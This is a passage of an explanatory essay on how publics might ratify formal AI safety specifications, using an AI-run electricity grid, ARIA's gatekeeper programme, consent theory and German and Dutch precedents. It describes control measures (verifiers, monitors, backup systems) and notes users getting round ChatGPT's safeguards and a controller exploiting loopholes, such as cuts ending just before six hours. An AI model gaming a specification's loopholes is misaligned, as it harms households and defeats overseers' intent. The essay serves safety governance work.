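# Informed ratification of formal AI safety specifications that the public cannot read

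## What a formal safety specification is and why anyone would be asked to approve it

A formal safety specification states what an AI system may or must do, in a language precise enough for a machine to check whether the system complies. The language can be a formal logic or a model that assigns probabilities to events. Control engineers routinely write such specifications for aircraft and other machines, and some AI researchers now want powerful AI systems to act only under them.

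A specification settles some questions that are not technical, such as how much extra risk of a blackout a country should accept. The researchers behind the idea therefore want the wider public to have a say. The strongest form of that would be ratification, in which a public, a legislature or a state formally approves the text and accepts it as binding, even though few citizens or legislators could read it.

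### World model, specification and verifier

The best-known version of the idea appears in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which begins with the weakness of testing. Tests can reveal unsafe behaviour, but finding none is weak evidence of safety, because the fault may lie in a case the testers did not try. Evaluators spent months testing ChatGPT before its release, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day. A "guaranteed safe" system would instead have a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

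The world model is a mathematical description of the part of the world in which the AI acts. It predicts what would happen after a given action, or how probable each outcome is. A model of a power grid would include the generators, the lines, the demand, the weather and the ways equipment fails. It can leave out anything irrelevant to the specification. When modellers can't predict behaviour, as is often the case with individual people, they can list a range of possible behaviours without assigning probabilities, and the guarantee then has to hold for the whole range.

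The safety specification states, in the world model's terms, which effects are acceptable and which are not. A rule against harming people becomes a formal specification only after someone has defined "harm" and "cause" as conditions on the model's variables.

The verifier is the program that checks whether the AI meets the specification in the world model. It does this by checking a certificate, which in the strongest case is a mathematical proof. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker guarantees. They rank guarantees from 0 to 10 and consider only levels 8 to 10 strong. Ad hoc tests are at level 1, a proven upper limit on the probability of failure is at level 9, and a proof short enough for humans to read is at level 10.

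David Dalrymple had already built a research programme around the idea at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposes a gatekeeper, an AI system that lets another AI act only within an agreed specification. Experts with AI assistants would write the world model and the specification, and human auditors would review every change to either. Powerful AI systems would then train a controller for the task and search for a proof that it stays within the specification. A small program would check the resulting proof certificate, and only a controller whose certificate was accepted would go into service. Dalrymple and colleagues add a monitor that compares incoming measurements with the world model, and a simpler backup system that takes over when the two diverge. A grid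 needs this backup because it isn't safe to switch off the controller with nothing to replace it.

A gatekeeper of this kind will turn away some harmless systems. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proved that no set of machine-checkable rules can certify every safe program without also certifying some unsafe ones, if the programs may run without limit. For example, a program might search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and perform a forbidden action only if it finds one. This program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it would amount to proving the conjecture. With a time limit, a checker can always be right, but for some programs it must run for about as long as the limit itself. Gatekeeping is still possible, because a gatekeeper can refuse whatever it cannot certify. In Pérez-Acle's simulations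 on 2.2 million random programs, the obstruction came from adversarial design and was not typical. Still, anyone who approves a specification accepts that some safe systems, possibly better ones, will stay out of service.

### The electricity grid example

Suppose that an AI operates a national electricity grid, one of the applications that Dalrymple proposed for an early demonstration. In English, the specification runs as follows. In every model of the grid in an agreed set, the AI may add at most 0.001 to the yearly probability that more than 100,000 households lose power for more than six hours, compared with the AI doing nothing. The formula is:

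For every m in M: Pₘ(B with the AI) − Pₘ(B with the AI doing nothing) ≤ 0.001

- M is the agreed set of world models. Engineers may disagree about how often cold spells coincide with still air, for instance, and each view can have its own model.
- m stands for any one model in that set. "For every m in M" means that the inequality has to hold in each model separately.
- B is the blackout event: within one year, more than 100,000 households lose power for more than six hours. Whether two outages of 60,000 households in the same week count as one event is a matter for the definition of terms, the part of the specification that ties its words to things measured or modelled.
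- Pₘ is the probability that model m gives to the event in brackets. The verifier needs it twice, once with the AI in control and once with the AI doing nothing.
- The sign ≤ means "at most", and 0.001 is the risk threshold, here the largest addition to the probability that the specification allows. It equals one in a thousand, or a tenth of a percentage point.

The formula limits how much the AI may add to the yearly chance of such a blackout, but not the total chance. In a model where that chance is 0.020 without the AI, the AI passes if the chance with it is no higher than 0.021.

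The words "for every" mean that the AI must meet the limit even under the most pessimistic model in M. If the AI's addition is 0.0002, 0.0004 and 0.0012 under three models, the average is 0.0006, but the AI fails because the third figure exceeds the limit of 0.001. Removing that third model from M would let the same AI pass without any change to the limit.

"Doing nothing" needs an even more careful definition, because someone or something must balance supply and demand on a grid at every moment. If the phrase means that nobody balances them, a blackout is close to certain in the comparison case, so the difference is negative for almost any AI and the limit rules out almost nothing. A sensible definition would leave the present operators and their equipment in charge.

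The subtraction also lets harms and benefits cancel. Suppose the AI would prevent blackouts in 0.6 per cent of possible years and cause new ones in 0.5 per cent. The net added risk is −0.1 percentage points, so the AI passes. The sample formula in Dalrymple's thesis instead sets a limit of one in ten thousand on the probability that somebody suffers a harm they would have escaped if the AI had done nothing. Applied to blackouts, that formula would count the whole 0.5 per cent, which is fifty times the limit, so the same AI would fail. Either formula could be loosely translated into English as "the AI must not add much risk".

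### Why the proof needs no human reader and its premises do

A certificate for a national grid could be far too long for anyone to read. Dalrymple and colleagues think this does not matter, because checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard. A few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. People have to understand that code, but they don't have to read the proof or the AI system.

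The checker does not test whether the premises are true or whether the conclusion is the one people wanted. A proof about the grid starts from the models in M, the definition of B and the limit of 0.001. If every model in M omits the simultaneous failure of two undersea cables, the proof is still valid and the certificate still passes, but the guarantee does not cover that failure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this qualification when it describes formal verification as "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". After a machine has checked that the system obeys the specification, someone still has to judge whether the specification describes what people want, which is called validation.

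Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to see how much a safety proof depends on its premises. If a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a proof that covers n steps supports a confidence of (1 − ε)ⁿ that the system will meet the specification in reality. For a grid model with one step per hour, n is 8,760 for a year, and if ε is one in a million, the confidence is about 0.991. The remaining 0.009 allows for error in the model and is nearly nine times as large as the 0.001 that voters would have been arguing about. Using several models instead of one reduces this risk only if at least one of them is right where the others are wrong.

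Progress in automated proof makes the premises matter more. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 edition of ARIA's programme thesis, that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which are the parts humans need to understand and audit.

Experts can do much of that auditing. A power engineer can judge whether a model of a transformer is sound, but power engineering can't show that an extra 0.001 is acceptable to the people who would lose power. In Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed safe system, the specification encodes society's criteria for risk, which collective deliberation should ideally determine. They also expect political benefits. Regulators and the public could challenge a developer's stated assumptions, as they can in other safety-critical industries. States that distrust one another could check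 certificates against a shared specification, much as the parties to nuclear treaties verify each other's activities. Both benefits require someone on each side who can read the specification or has good reason to trust a person who can.

### ARIA's programme and the public's part in it

ARIA backed the programme with £59 million. Besides a working prototype, Dalrymple hoped for scientific agreement that gatekeepers were feasible within 15 years and that AI inside them could yield more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unconstrained AI along the way. Rival powers might then find it in their own interest to use the most capable AI only in that form. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) added a warning that any recipe for AI systems that certifiably follow arbitrary specifications carries a "substantial risk", because the people affected might have had too little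 part in writing the specifications.

The programme responded with a call for proposals on 15 October 2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call (2024) offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams from economics, law and the social and political sciences, for up to 18 months, with another £1 million to follow for studies of social impact. ARIA wanted tools that representative groups could use to deliberate about specifications and acceptable risk thresholds. It also wanted bargaining methods for when people's goals and tolerance of risk cannot be reconciled, ways to elicit societal risk curves, which relate the frequency of accidents to the number of deaths, and decision procedures that a research organisation could write into its bylaws. The call mentions explanation to the public only in passing, as one of several sources of legitimacy.

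Thirteen months later the programme changed course. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities the programme had meant to develop would probably arrive without it. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand, which had a budget of £18 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page. Nora Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* front page. Under the new thesis, the £18 million goes to tools for writing, checking and auditing formal texts, which will be applied first to cybersecurity and later to energy and other fields. Ammann also judges that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and has turned the programme towards making society more resilient.

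No public has yet ratified a formal AI safety specification, and the methods for doing so are still a research topic. Ammann lists public deliberation over acceptable risks and specifications among the programme's open challenges, aiming for specifications close to what affected publics "would endorse on reflection". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats specifying behaviour for several stakeholders at once as a research problem. A general treaty on gatekeepers is further off, so the first real case will probably be more like the grid, with a regulator or parliament in one country deciding whether to put the text for one system to the public.

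### Whether anyone can write such a specification for general-purpose AI

Grids are among the easier cases, and critics doubt that the method extends much further. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs hold for systems of symbols and not for the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their guarantee covered only faults in the program, which by one analysis make up about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. A model of the gravest AI threats would have to include human bodies and minds, and some harms, such as misinformation, are hard to define. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that a world model and a specification do not solve the problem, "you've just moved it around a bit", since somebody must still show that the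 model matches reality. Nora Ammann has replied that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it is sound. If a model puts a temperature only somewhere below 50 degrees, and that is true, any guarantee derived from it still holds. Ammann also argues that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them open to inspection. But Ammann concedes that the method is poorly suited to chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain, and to problems that depend on what individual people do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* supports the critics on present practice, having found in 2025 that current methods could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems. The critics' case is much weaker against a bounded system with well-understood physics, but a ratification vote on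 a specification for "AI in general" would be premature.

### Charters in ordinary language

Some developers already train general-purpose AI models on rules of another sort, written constitutions or charters that describe in ordinary language how the model should behave. A charter for the grid might tell the AI never to put the public's electricity supply at undue risk. Any voter can understand that sentence, but nobody can work out from it whether the AI may accept an extra 0.003 chance of a large blackout in exchange for lower bills, because the trained model applies the words in a way that outsiders cannot inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues put rules of this kind, which a black-box AI interprets, at level 2 on a scale of specifications that runs from 0 to 7. Pérez-Acle recalls Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which are short and meant to be complete, though Asimov's stories about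 them centre on cases they left unsettled. He still sees some use in charters, since they improve behaviour on the tasks for which developers train and test their models.

Hybrids lie between the two. At level 4 of the same scale, the top of the specification is written in logic, but learned neural networks stand in for concepts such as harm. Experts could read the logic but not the networks that define those concepts.

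The grid formula clearly rules out the extra 0.003. Because that exceeds 0.001, no valid certificate can exist and the controller stays out of service. But the formula covers only the harm that somebody wrote into it. An AI could cut off 90,000 households for five hours every week without breaching it, though almost any reader of the charter would call that an undue risk. A voter can object to the charter after one reading, but to object to the formula they must first discover that it permits the weekly cuts.

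## Deciding what counts as informed consent

Suppose a majority approves the grid specification and learns a year later that it lets the AI cut off 90,000 households for five hours every week. Many will feel cheated, although nobody lied to them and the text was public all along. Whether they gave informed consent depends on the standard used, and an organiser should set that standard before the vote, since afterwards it is tempting to pick one that the vote met.

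The term "informed consent" comes from medicine, where a patient agrees to an operation after learning what it involves. Ratification is harder in one respect, because a patient decides only for themselves, while a majority also binds everyone who voted no, few of whom can leave the national grid. Political philosophy and medical ethics offer five standards that an organiser could adopt. They differ over how much people must know, and one does not require consent at all.

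### Understanding the text

The most demanding standard requires people to be able to understand the rules they live under. The usual starting point is John Rawls's idea of publicity. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined free and equal people choosing principles for their society, and he let them consider only principles that could work if everyone knew them. An arrangement that stays stable only while people misunderstand it fails this condition. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls extended the condition to the reasons behind the principles. Citizens should be able to argue about constitutional essentials from plain truths that are widely accepted or available to them, rather than from disputed economic theory.

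The best argument for the standard is that people can't protect their interests under a rule they don't understand. Someone who runs a dialysis machine at home needs to know that the grid specification doesn't count a five-hour power cut as a harm. Otherwise they have no reason to buy a battery, join a campaign or vote no.

But no modern state meets the standard. Hardly anyone can read the rules on aircraft certification or bank capital, and a ban on unreadable rules would remove many that keep people safe. Rawls applied publicity to principles of justice, not to every regulation, so a defender can require only that citizens understand the principle for sharing out the risk of blackouts, and let engineers write the formula. That helps only if the formula carries out the principle, and the weekly cuts show how it can fail to do so without any citizen noticing.

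### Freedom from deception

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks that complete consent is impossible even for experts. In "Some Limits of Informed Consent" (2003), she points out that people consent to a thing under a description. If someone agrees to A, and A entails B, they have not necessarily agreed to B. A voter who accepts "at most 0.001" has not thereby accepted the weekly cuts, though the formula permits them. Any text has endless consequences, so adding information can never make consent complete. O'Neill gives consent procedures the more modest purpose of protecting people from deception and coercion. For this, people should control how much information they receive and be able to withdraw their consent.

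Neil Manson and O'Neill developed the idea in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), which treats consent as a waiver. Cutting someone open is normally a serious wrong, and a patient who consents to surgery waives their protection against it for one purpose. The doctor therefore has to explain accurately what the patient is waiving, in terms that this patient can follow. A hundred pages of disclosure can fail to do this even when one honest page would be enough. In the grid vote, citizens would need a truthful account of the protection they were giving up and reliable answers to any other questions they chose to ask, but they would not have to read the formula.

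The main objection is that people who can't read a text will struggle to judge who explains it reliably. Patients have some help because doctors hold licences, owe a duty of care and can be sued, and a second opinion is often available. The developer of a grid AI, however, wants a yes vote and may employ most of the people who understand the specification. Even honest explainers may not have noticed that the formula permits the weekly cuts, in which case voters don't know what they are approving, although nobody has deceived them. The idea of a waiver also fits a vote awkwardly, because each patient waives only their own protection, while a majority also waives the minority's.

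### Consent through representatives

Citizens rarely consent to a statute directly. Their representatives vote on it, and theories of authorisation explain how that vote can bind everyone else. In the classic version, from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), the representative acts, but the people who authorised them own the act as if they had performed it themselves. A parliament that ratifies the grid specification would commit the public much as an agent commits a company by signing a contract.

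This division of labour has several advantages. A parliamentary committee can spend months questioning engineers about a text that most voters would spend ten minutes on. It can demand changes and offer concessions in return, and voters can remove its members at the next election. States already ratify treaties this way, including some with long technical annexes that few legislators have read.

Those unread annexes also point to the weakness, which is that voters can give legislators authority but not an understanding of the specification. If no legislator understands it, neither the voters nor the legislators have given informed consent. Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), criticised authorisation theories for considering how representatives get their power but not how well they use it. Hobbes held that an agreement does not bind people if it goes beyond the authority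 they gave. Voters who chose a parliament for its plans on taxes and hospitals may doubt that they authorised it to accept a new kind of blackout risk. A citizens' panel chosen by lot would have time to study the text but would not be elected, and some theorists object to asking everyone else to defer to it.

### Endorsement on reflection

Ammann's aim for ARIA's programme was specifications close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection. This standard is hypothetical, and a developer in a hurry could use it as a replacement for real approval. Ammann does not propose this, and also asks for institutions that are accountable and open to challenge.

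Considering what people would endorse if they understood the text has advantages over relying on their votes alone. Votes reflect people's mistakes as well as their values, and a voter who failed to notice the weekly cuts may approve a text they would reject after an hour's study. Hypothetical endorsement can also include people who have no vote, such as children and future customers. Doctors reason similarly when they treat an unconscious patient.

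Ronald Dworkin made the standard objection in a 1973 essay on Rawls, reprinted in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), arguing that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose I own a painting and don't know its value. I would have sold it to you for $100 on Monday if you had asked, but on Tuesday I learn that it is worth far more. It would be absurd for a court to make me sell it for $100 on Wednesday because I would have accepted that price on Monday. The reasons that would have persuaded someone may be good, but then they have to justify the result by themselves, and the imagined agreement adds nothing. If there is a good case for the limit of 0.001, the government can put that case to the voters, but it can't use it to treat them as already bound.

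There is also a practical worry that the person who decides what the public would think, and how much reflection and what information to assume, will often be the person who drafted the specification.

### The power to contest

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) judges power by whether the people under it can effectively contest its use at any time, not by whether they consented to it. It defines freedom as the absence of domination, which means not being subject to another's arbitrary power, and people who consent to a master can still be dominated. Pettit names three preconditions for effective contestation: decision-makers must give reasons that others can challenge, people must have a channel for raising the challenge, and some forum must hear it properly. For the grid, that could mean published world models, a right of complaint for anyone who loses electricity, and a tribunal that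 can order changes to the specification.

This is appealing for a text that voters cannot read, because nobody has to foresee the weekly cuts when they vote. Households that suffer the cuts can complain and get the rule changed, whether they voted no or voted yes by mistake.

However, people can contest only what they can detect. Suppose the yearly chance of a large blackout is 0.020 without the AI. If the AI adds the permitted 0.001, the chance of ten years without a large blackout is about 81 per cent. If it adds 0.003, three times the limit, the chance is about 79 per cent. Residents could live through ten years in either case without any sign of whether the AI was exceeding the limit. Challenging the risk itself would mean challenging the models, which takes specialists. Contestation also comes too late for anyone who dies in the first blackout, and it does not help people decide whether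 to switch the system on.

### The 2009 judgment on voting machines

German judges have twice decided how much of a technical procedure citizens must be able to follow. Both cases concerned elections, so their reasoning applies to a safety specification only by analogy, but the judges chose between standards much like these and gave detailed reasons.

In the federal election of 2005, about two million people voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored the votes only on an electronic module, counted them internally and could print the totals. A federal technical institute had tested a sample machine, and the Interior Ministry had approved that type of machine. The ministry refused public requests for the test reports, citing company secrets, and two voters challenged the election.

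The Federal Constitutional Court (2009) ruled that this use of the machines was unconstitutional. The judges reasoned that elections in a republic are the joint concern of all citizens, so each citizen must be able to check the essential steps reliably and without special technical knowledge. A Nedap machine showed voters only a message that it had registered a vote. Election officials could confirm that the number of votes matched the number of voters, but not that the machine had recorded each vote correctly. A single software fault can also affect every machine that runs the program, whereas fraud with paper ballots takes great effort and carries a high risk of discovery.

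The government cited safeguards including seals, official testing and criminal penalties, but the court held that none of these could replace a check by citizens. Even publishing the source code would help little, because only specialists could evaluate it. A voting computer could still be lawful if it also printed a paper record that the voter could inspect and officials could later recount. The court accepted that other constitutional aims can justify exceptions, as wider participation does for postal voting, but saw no such aim here. Faster results did not qualify, because paper counts already gave a preliminary result within hours.

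The election stood because there was no evidence of error or abuse involving the machines, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2009). But 2005 was the last federal election in which local authorities could use them, according to the Federal Returning Officer's *Voting machines*. A strict standard of checkability can keep a technology out of use even when judges have not ruled it out.

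### The 2023 judgment on seat allocation

The second case was about a rule that was hard to read. Germans cast one vote for a local candidate and another for a party list. If a party won more local seats than its share of the list vote would give it, it kept the extra seats, and for some years the other parties had received additional seats to compensate. This had enlarged parliament to 709 members by 2017. To slow the growth, a 2020 law left up to three of the extra seats without compensation and offset others against the same party's lists in other states. In 2021 all three uncompensated seats went to the Bavarian CSU.

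The law set all this out in dense cross-references. It did not make clear whether "up to three" meant three per list, three per party or three in total, and the judges took several pages to conclude that it meant three in total. A group of 216 members of parliament argued that an electoral law this obscure was unconstitutional.

The court upheld it by five votes to three. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The 2020 Federal Elections Act is constitutional* (2023), its official summary, the majority accepted that voters would probably not understand the details from the text alone. It gave three main reasons why this did not matter:

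- The rules mainly address the electoral bodies that calculate the seats. They ask nothing of voters, and the officials who apply them can do so correctly.
- Voters could get reliable information about the general effect of their votes. The law adjusted a system they already knew, politicians had argued about it in public, and the Federal Returning Officer had published model calculations.
- The text contained no wording that disguised its real content.

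In the full judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court (2023) added that parliament need not choose a simple electoral system just to make it easy to describe. Clearer drafting is desirable, but the constitution does not require it. Voters must still be able to understand roughly how votes become seats.

The three dissenting judges rejected each of these reasons. They argued that if a rule's content matters to the decision voters have to make, it doesn't matter whom the rule addresses. Rough outlines are not enough, in their view, because voters would then exercise their most important democratic right without being able to foresee the effect of their vote. Avoiding disguise, they said, is only a minimum requirement and falls well short of clarity. They said the published calculations couldn't make up for an unclear law, because parliament itself owes voters a clear one and can't hand that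 duty to a third party, whose explanation might also differ from what parliament meant. The majority answered that the calculations couldn't differ from what parliament meant, because the law fixed the result.

### Whether the two judgments conflict

The Federal Constitutional Court's 2009 and 2023 rulings are compatible because they addressed different questions. In 2009 the judges asked whether citizens could check that a machine had recorded and counted their votes. In 2023 they asked whether citizens had to be able to understand a rule by reading it. Someone can watch a paper count without knowing the seat formula, and knowing the formula doesn't help anyone see inside a Nedap machine. The 2023 majority made a similar distinction. It cited the earlier ruling, agreed that the public must be able to observe how officials determine the result, and held that how clear a rule must be depends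 partly on whether it governs the act of voting or the calculation that follows.

The reasoning in the two judgments is less consistent. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court also wanted voters to understand how officials assign and count the votes as a whole, and it refused to let specialists stand in for citizens. In 2023 the majority let voters rely on specialists' explanations. The dissenters quoted the 2009 judgment in support.

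One way to reconcile the two is to ask who can repeat the step. Rival parties, journalists and academics can each redo a seat calculation from published vote totals, so a mistake would probably be found. Nobody could redo a Nedap machine's count, because the only record was the machine's own. On this reading, citizens may rely on experts when many independent experts can repeat the calculation and some of them would gain from exposing an error. The judges did not give this reasoning, and the 2009 requirement that each citizen be able to check is evidence against it. It is still the most useful lesson for a text that only specialists can read.

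### Which judgment suits a safety specification

The majority's position in 2023 is the better model for the text of a specification. The grid formula resembles the seat-allocation law in that specialists and a verifier apply it, and its precision makes it hard to read. Requiring citizens to understand the text unaided would exclude every formal specification, including good ones. Even the dissenters confined their demand to electoral law and denied that parliament has a general duty to write laws that people can follow without expert help.

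But the majority's reasons apply only in part. German voters were choosing parties under the seat-allocation law, whereas voters in a ratification decide on the specification itself. Its content matters to their decision, so writing the formula for engineers does not remove the need for voters to understand it. German voters also had decades of experience with the system that the 2020 law adjusted, while no public has ever ratified a formal safety specification. The grid's organisers would have to create the conditions the court found already in place. Above all, they would need to publish worked examples from a body with no stake in the result and leave opponents enough time to challenge them.

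Another passage in the 2023 judgment points towards a stricter standard. It discusses an earlier decision that laws permitting secret surveillance must be especially easy to understand. The people affected often don't notice the intrusion and can't challenge it in court, so ordinary practice and litigation do little to clarify what such laws mean. The majority did not apply that decision because officials allocate seats in the open. But when an AI adds a small probability of blackout, the people exposed to the added risk can't perceive it. This is a reason to ask for more than a rough outline when the text deals with risks that nobody can observe directly.

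The 2009 judgment applies better to the system's operation than to the text of its specification. Even if a certificate for the grid controller is sound, residents have to trust that it covers the system now running their grid, just as voters had to trust that the official approval of a sample voting machine covered the machines they used. A mistake in one definition would also affect every decision the controller makes, as one software fault would have affected every Nedap machine. The closest equivalent to a paper ballot would be a public log of outages, kept by someone other than the AI's operator, which residents could compare with their own hours without power. Residents would need no technical knowledge to see from the log how many households lost power, for how long, and whether the operator classed the event as a large blackout, though the log could not confirm a probability of 0.001.

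### Four working tests

An organiser can ask four practical questions, but can't apply five rival philosophies at every step from drafting to enforcement. None of the questions comes from endorsement on reflection, because nobody can observe what a public would have thought on reflection. That standard is more useful as an aim for drafters.

1. **Can the approvers predict what the text allows in concrete cases?** This comes from the standard of understanding, but it asks for correct predictions instead of unaided reading. Approvers of the grid specification should know that it permits the weekly cuts to 90,000 households. They should know that it refuses an AI that adds 0.0012 under one model, however well that AI does under the others, and that it passes an AI that prevents slightly more blackouts than it causes. They may use explanations to work this out, and will probably need to, since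 experiments have found that even people with training often misread formal specifications. The tools that Ammann wants for auditors, which would bring edge cases and hidden assumptions to the surface, could supply harder cases.

2. **Were they free of material deception?** This is O'Neill's standard, and the German majority's point about disguised wording belongs with it. A false belief is material if correcting it could change someone's vote. A leaflet promising that "no home faces more than a one-in-a-thousand risk" would fail, because the limit applies to the added risk of a large blackout and not to the total risk for any home. So would a leaflet that gave the right figure but left out that "doing nothing" meant a grid with no operators. Deception strictly speaking requires intent. An organiser should also count honest mistakes in official material, since they mislead voters just as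 badly.

3. **Could they refuse or amend?** The test comes from theories of authorisation, because a representative who can only say yes is not exercising anyone's authority. O'Neill's concern with coercion supports it too. If the government has already dismissed the human operators, a no vote means a dark country and the choice is not a real one. Legislators should be able to propose a limit of 0.0005, or to count blackouts of 50,000 households. A referendum usually offers only yes or no, so the chance to amend has to come earlier, while the text is still a draft.

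4. **Can they object later?** This is Pettit's standard, and it also covers O'Neill's demand that people be able to withdraw consent. Residents need enough published information to build a complaint, somewhere to take it, and a body with the power to change the specification or suspend the controller. Because nobody can feel an extra 0.002 of yearly risk, they also need access to specialists who can challenge the world models on their behalf.

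A good result on one test can make up for a weak result on another, within limits. If residents can get a bad rule changed within weeks, it matters less that many of them mispredicted a few cases on polling day. Accurate prediction matters far more when returning the grid to human control would take years, or when a bad rule could kill someone. No test result can make up for material deception, because residents who were given a false account of the text did not approve the text itself. The remedy is to correct the account and hold the vote again.

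## Choosing which parts people are asked to approve

All four tests refer to "the text", but the text on a ballot could be anything from one sentence about reliable electricity to the whole package, including thousands of pages of grid models. The organiser has to choose which parts people approve and which parts others decide on their behalf. Almost every part can change how much risk the AI is allowed to impose, including parts that look purely technical.

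### The six layers of the package

| Layer | In the grid example | Who can judge it | What can go wrong without a vote on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Cheaper electricity from a grid about as reliable as today's | Anyone | The specification solves a problem that people didn't care about and ignores one that they did |
| Risk threshold | 0.001 | Anyone who knows what the figure is added to and what a stricter one would cost | Engineers or the developer decide how much danger other people bear |
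| Definitions of terms | "Household", "lose power", "doing nothing" | Anyone who sees worked cases, with help from people who know the data | Drafters can loosen the limit without touching the number |
| Formula | Subtract one risk from the other, separately in every model | Statisticians and logicians, though anyone can judge its results in a concrete case | The approved number stays in place under a weaker rule |
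| World model | The set M of grid models | Power engineers, meteorologists and their professional rivals | Optimistic models let almost any AI pass |
| Verifier | The program that checks the certificate | Software specialists from more than one institution | A faulty program accepts invalid certificates |

Voters can add little to the last two layers, because a vote can't make a model of a transformer correct or fix a bug in the verifier. But choosing the models is partly a question of values. For example, the decision whether to include the most pessimistic model of cold, windless weather in M affects how cautious the country will be. Ammann counts acceptable levels of risk among the choices that need legitimacy with the people they affect, and the same reasoning applies to the rules for admitting a model to M.

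### How the same 0.001 can permit different risks

Suppose M contains ten models. In nine of them, the AI adds 0.0002 to the yearly probability of a large blackout, and in the tenth it adds 0.008. The average, 0.00098, is within the limit, but the AI still fails because the tenth figure is eight times the limit.

An average is also easy to shift. If two of the nine favourable models turn out to be near-copies and the engineers merge them, the average over the remaining nine models rises to 0.00107 and the AI fails, although nobody has learned anything new about the grid. A developer could also add near-copies of favourable models to lower the average. Copies make no difference under the "every model" rule, but a single eccentric model can block a good system, so the developer has a motive to keep unfavourable models out of M. Without understanding the models, voters can still say whether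 an AI should go into service when one credible team in ten thinks it is eight times too dangerous.

The threshold is just as easy to misread, because "one in a thousand" is the yearly risk the AI may add, not the total. If the yearly chance of a large blackout is 2 per cent without the AI, the permitted total is 2.1 per cent. A voter who takes "one in a thousand" for the total would expect about a 3 per cent chance of a large blackout over thirty years. The specification allows about 47 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent without the AI. The comparison also needs a date, because if "doing nothing" later comes to mean leaving the previous version of the AI in charge, each upgrade may add another 0.1 percentage points, and after ten upgrades the yearly total could reach 3 per cent.

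Power cuts of five hours and fifty minutes never count, however many homes they hit or how often they happen. If the clock restarts whenever the power returns, the AI could give every home ten minutes of electricity after each cut. Homes would be without power for 23 hours and 20 minutes a day, yet the year would count as having no large blackouts. That case is extreme, but a controller that looks for the cheapest plan within the limit will tend to end its cuts just before the six-hour mark. A limit on household-hours would close this gap, since cutting power to a million homes for five hours and fifty minutes comes to 5.8 million household-hours. But one hour in six homes and six hours in one home both come to six household-hours, and someone on home dialysis may cope with the first but not the second. The approvers would have to choose between the measures or set a limit on each.

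The word "household" also matters, because a power company's records may list metered accounts rather than homes. A block of 100 flats with one shared meter is a single account. Cutting power to 1,200 such blocks would affect 120,000 homes but add only 1,200 to the count, while an empty holiday cottage with its own meter would add one. An AI that had to cut someone off could stay within the limit more easily by choosing these blocks, so their tenants would bear more of the risk. Few voters would guess from the word "household" that homes are counted this way, and most would have an opinion once they knew.

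### Risk curves

The formula also does not distinguish between blackouts by size once they pass the minimum. A seven-hour cut to 101,000 households and a two-week national blackout both count as event B, so the AI could use its entire allowance of 0.001 on the national one. Risk analysts account for size with an F-N curve. Its horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and its vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people.

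To draw one, analysts list the possible accidents with their probabilities and death tolls, then add up the probabilities from the deadliest accident downwards. Here are three invented kinds of blackout:

| Deaths in the blackout (N) | Yearly probability of this kind | Yearly probability of at least N deaths (F) | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.002 | 0.0021 | 0.08 |
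| 2 | 0.02 | 0.0221 | 0.04 |

The rarest kind of blackout accounts for most of the expected deaths. A vote on how often blackouts happen would not reflect this, and a vote on the expected total of 0.32 deaths a year would not distinguish one catastrophe from many small accidents.

A society can draw its limit as a line on the same diagram. If the line permits accidents with 1,000 deaths a tenth as often as accidents with 100, each death counts about the same. If it permits them only a hundredth as often, it reflects a special aversion to catastrophes. Engineering calculations can't settle how steep the line should be, which is a good reason to ask the public. In its call, ARIA sought ways to elicit such curves from society and use them in safety evaluations, fairness criteria and decisions about deployment. The nuclear and aviation industries already use F-N curves, and ARIA wanted to adapt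 them to high-stakes AI.

An F-N curve doesn't show how risk is distributed among people. One valley at the end of a weak power line could face nearly all the risk while the national curve looked acceptable. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, therefore separates the total effect on society from the risk to individuals. Regulators who care about both need to set a separate limit for each.

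### The Dutch flood standards

Dutch law on flood defences is a close precedent for a legislature approving numbers of this kind. After a flood killed about 1,800 people in 1953, the government's advisers began to calculate how strong the dikes should be. Since 1 January 2017, the law has set a maximum yearly probability of flooding for each stretch of the main defences. Dutch Water Sector, a trade publication, described this as the world's first national flood standard based on estimated flood probabilities and put the cost at €14 billion up to 2028.

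ENW, a Dutch network of experts on flood protection, explains how the advisers derived the numbers. They began with a limit for individuals, a chance of at most 1 in 100,000 a year of dying in a flood. They calculated that chance as follows:

yearly probability of a flood × probability of dying in it × share of people not evacuated

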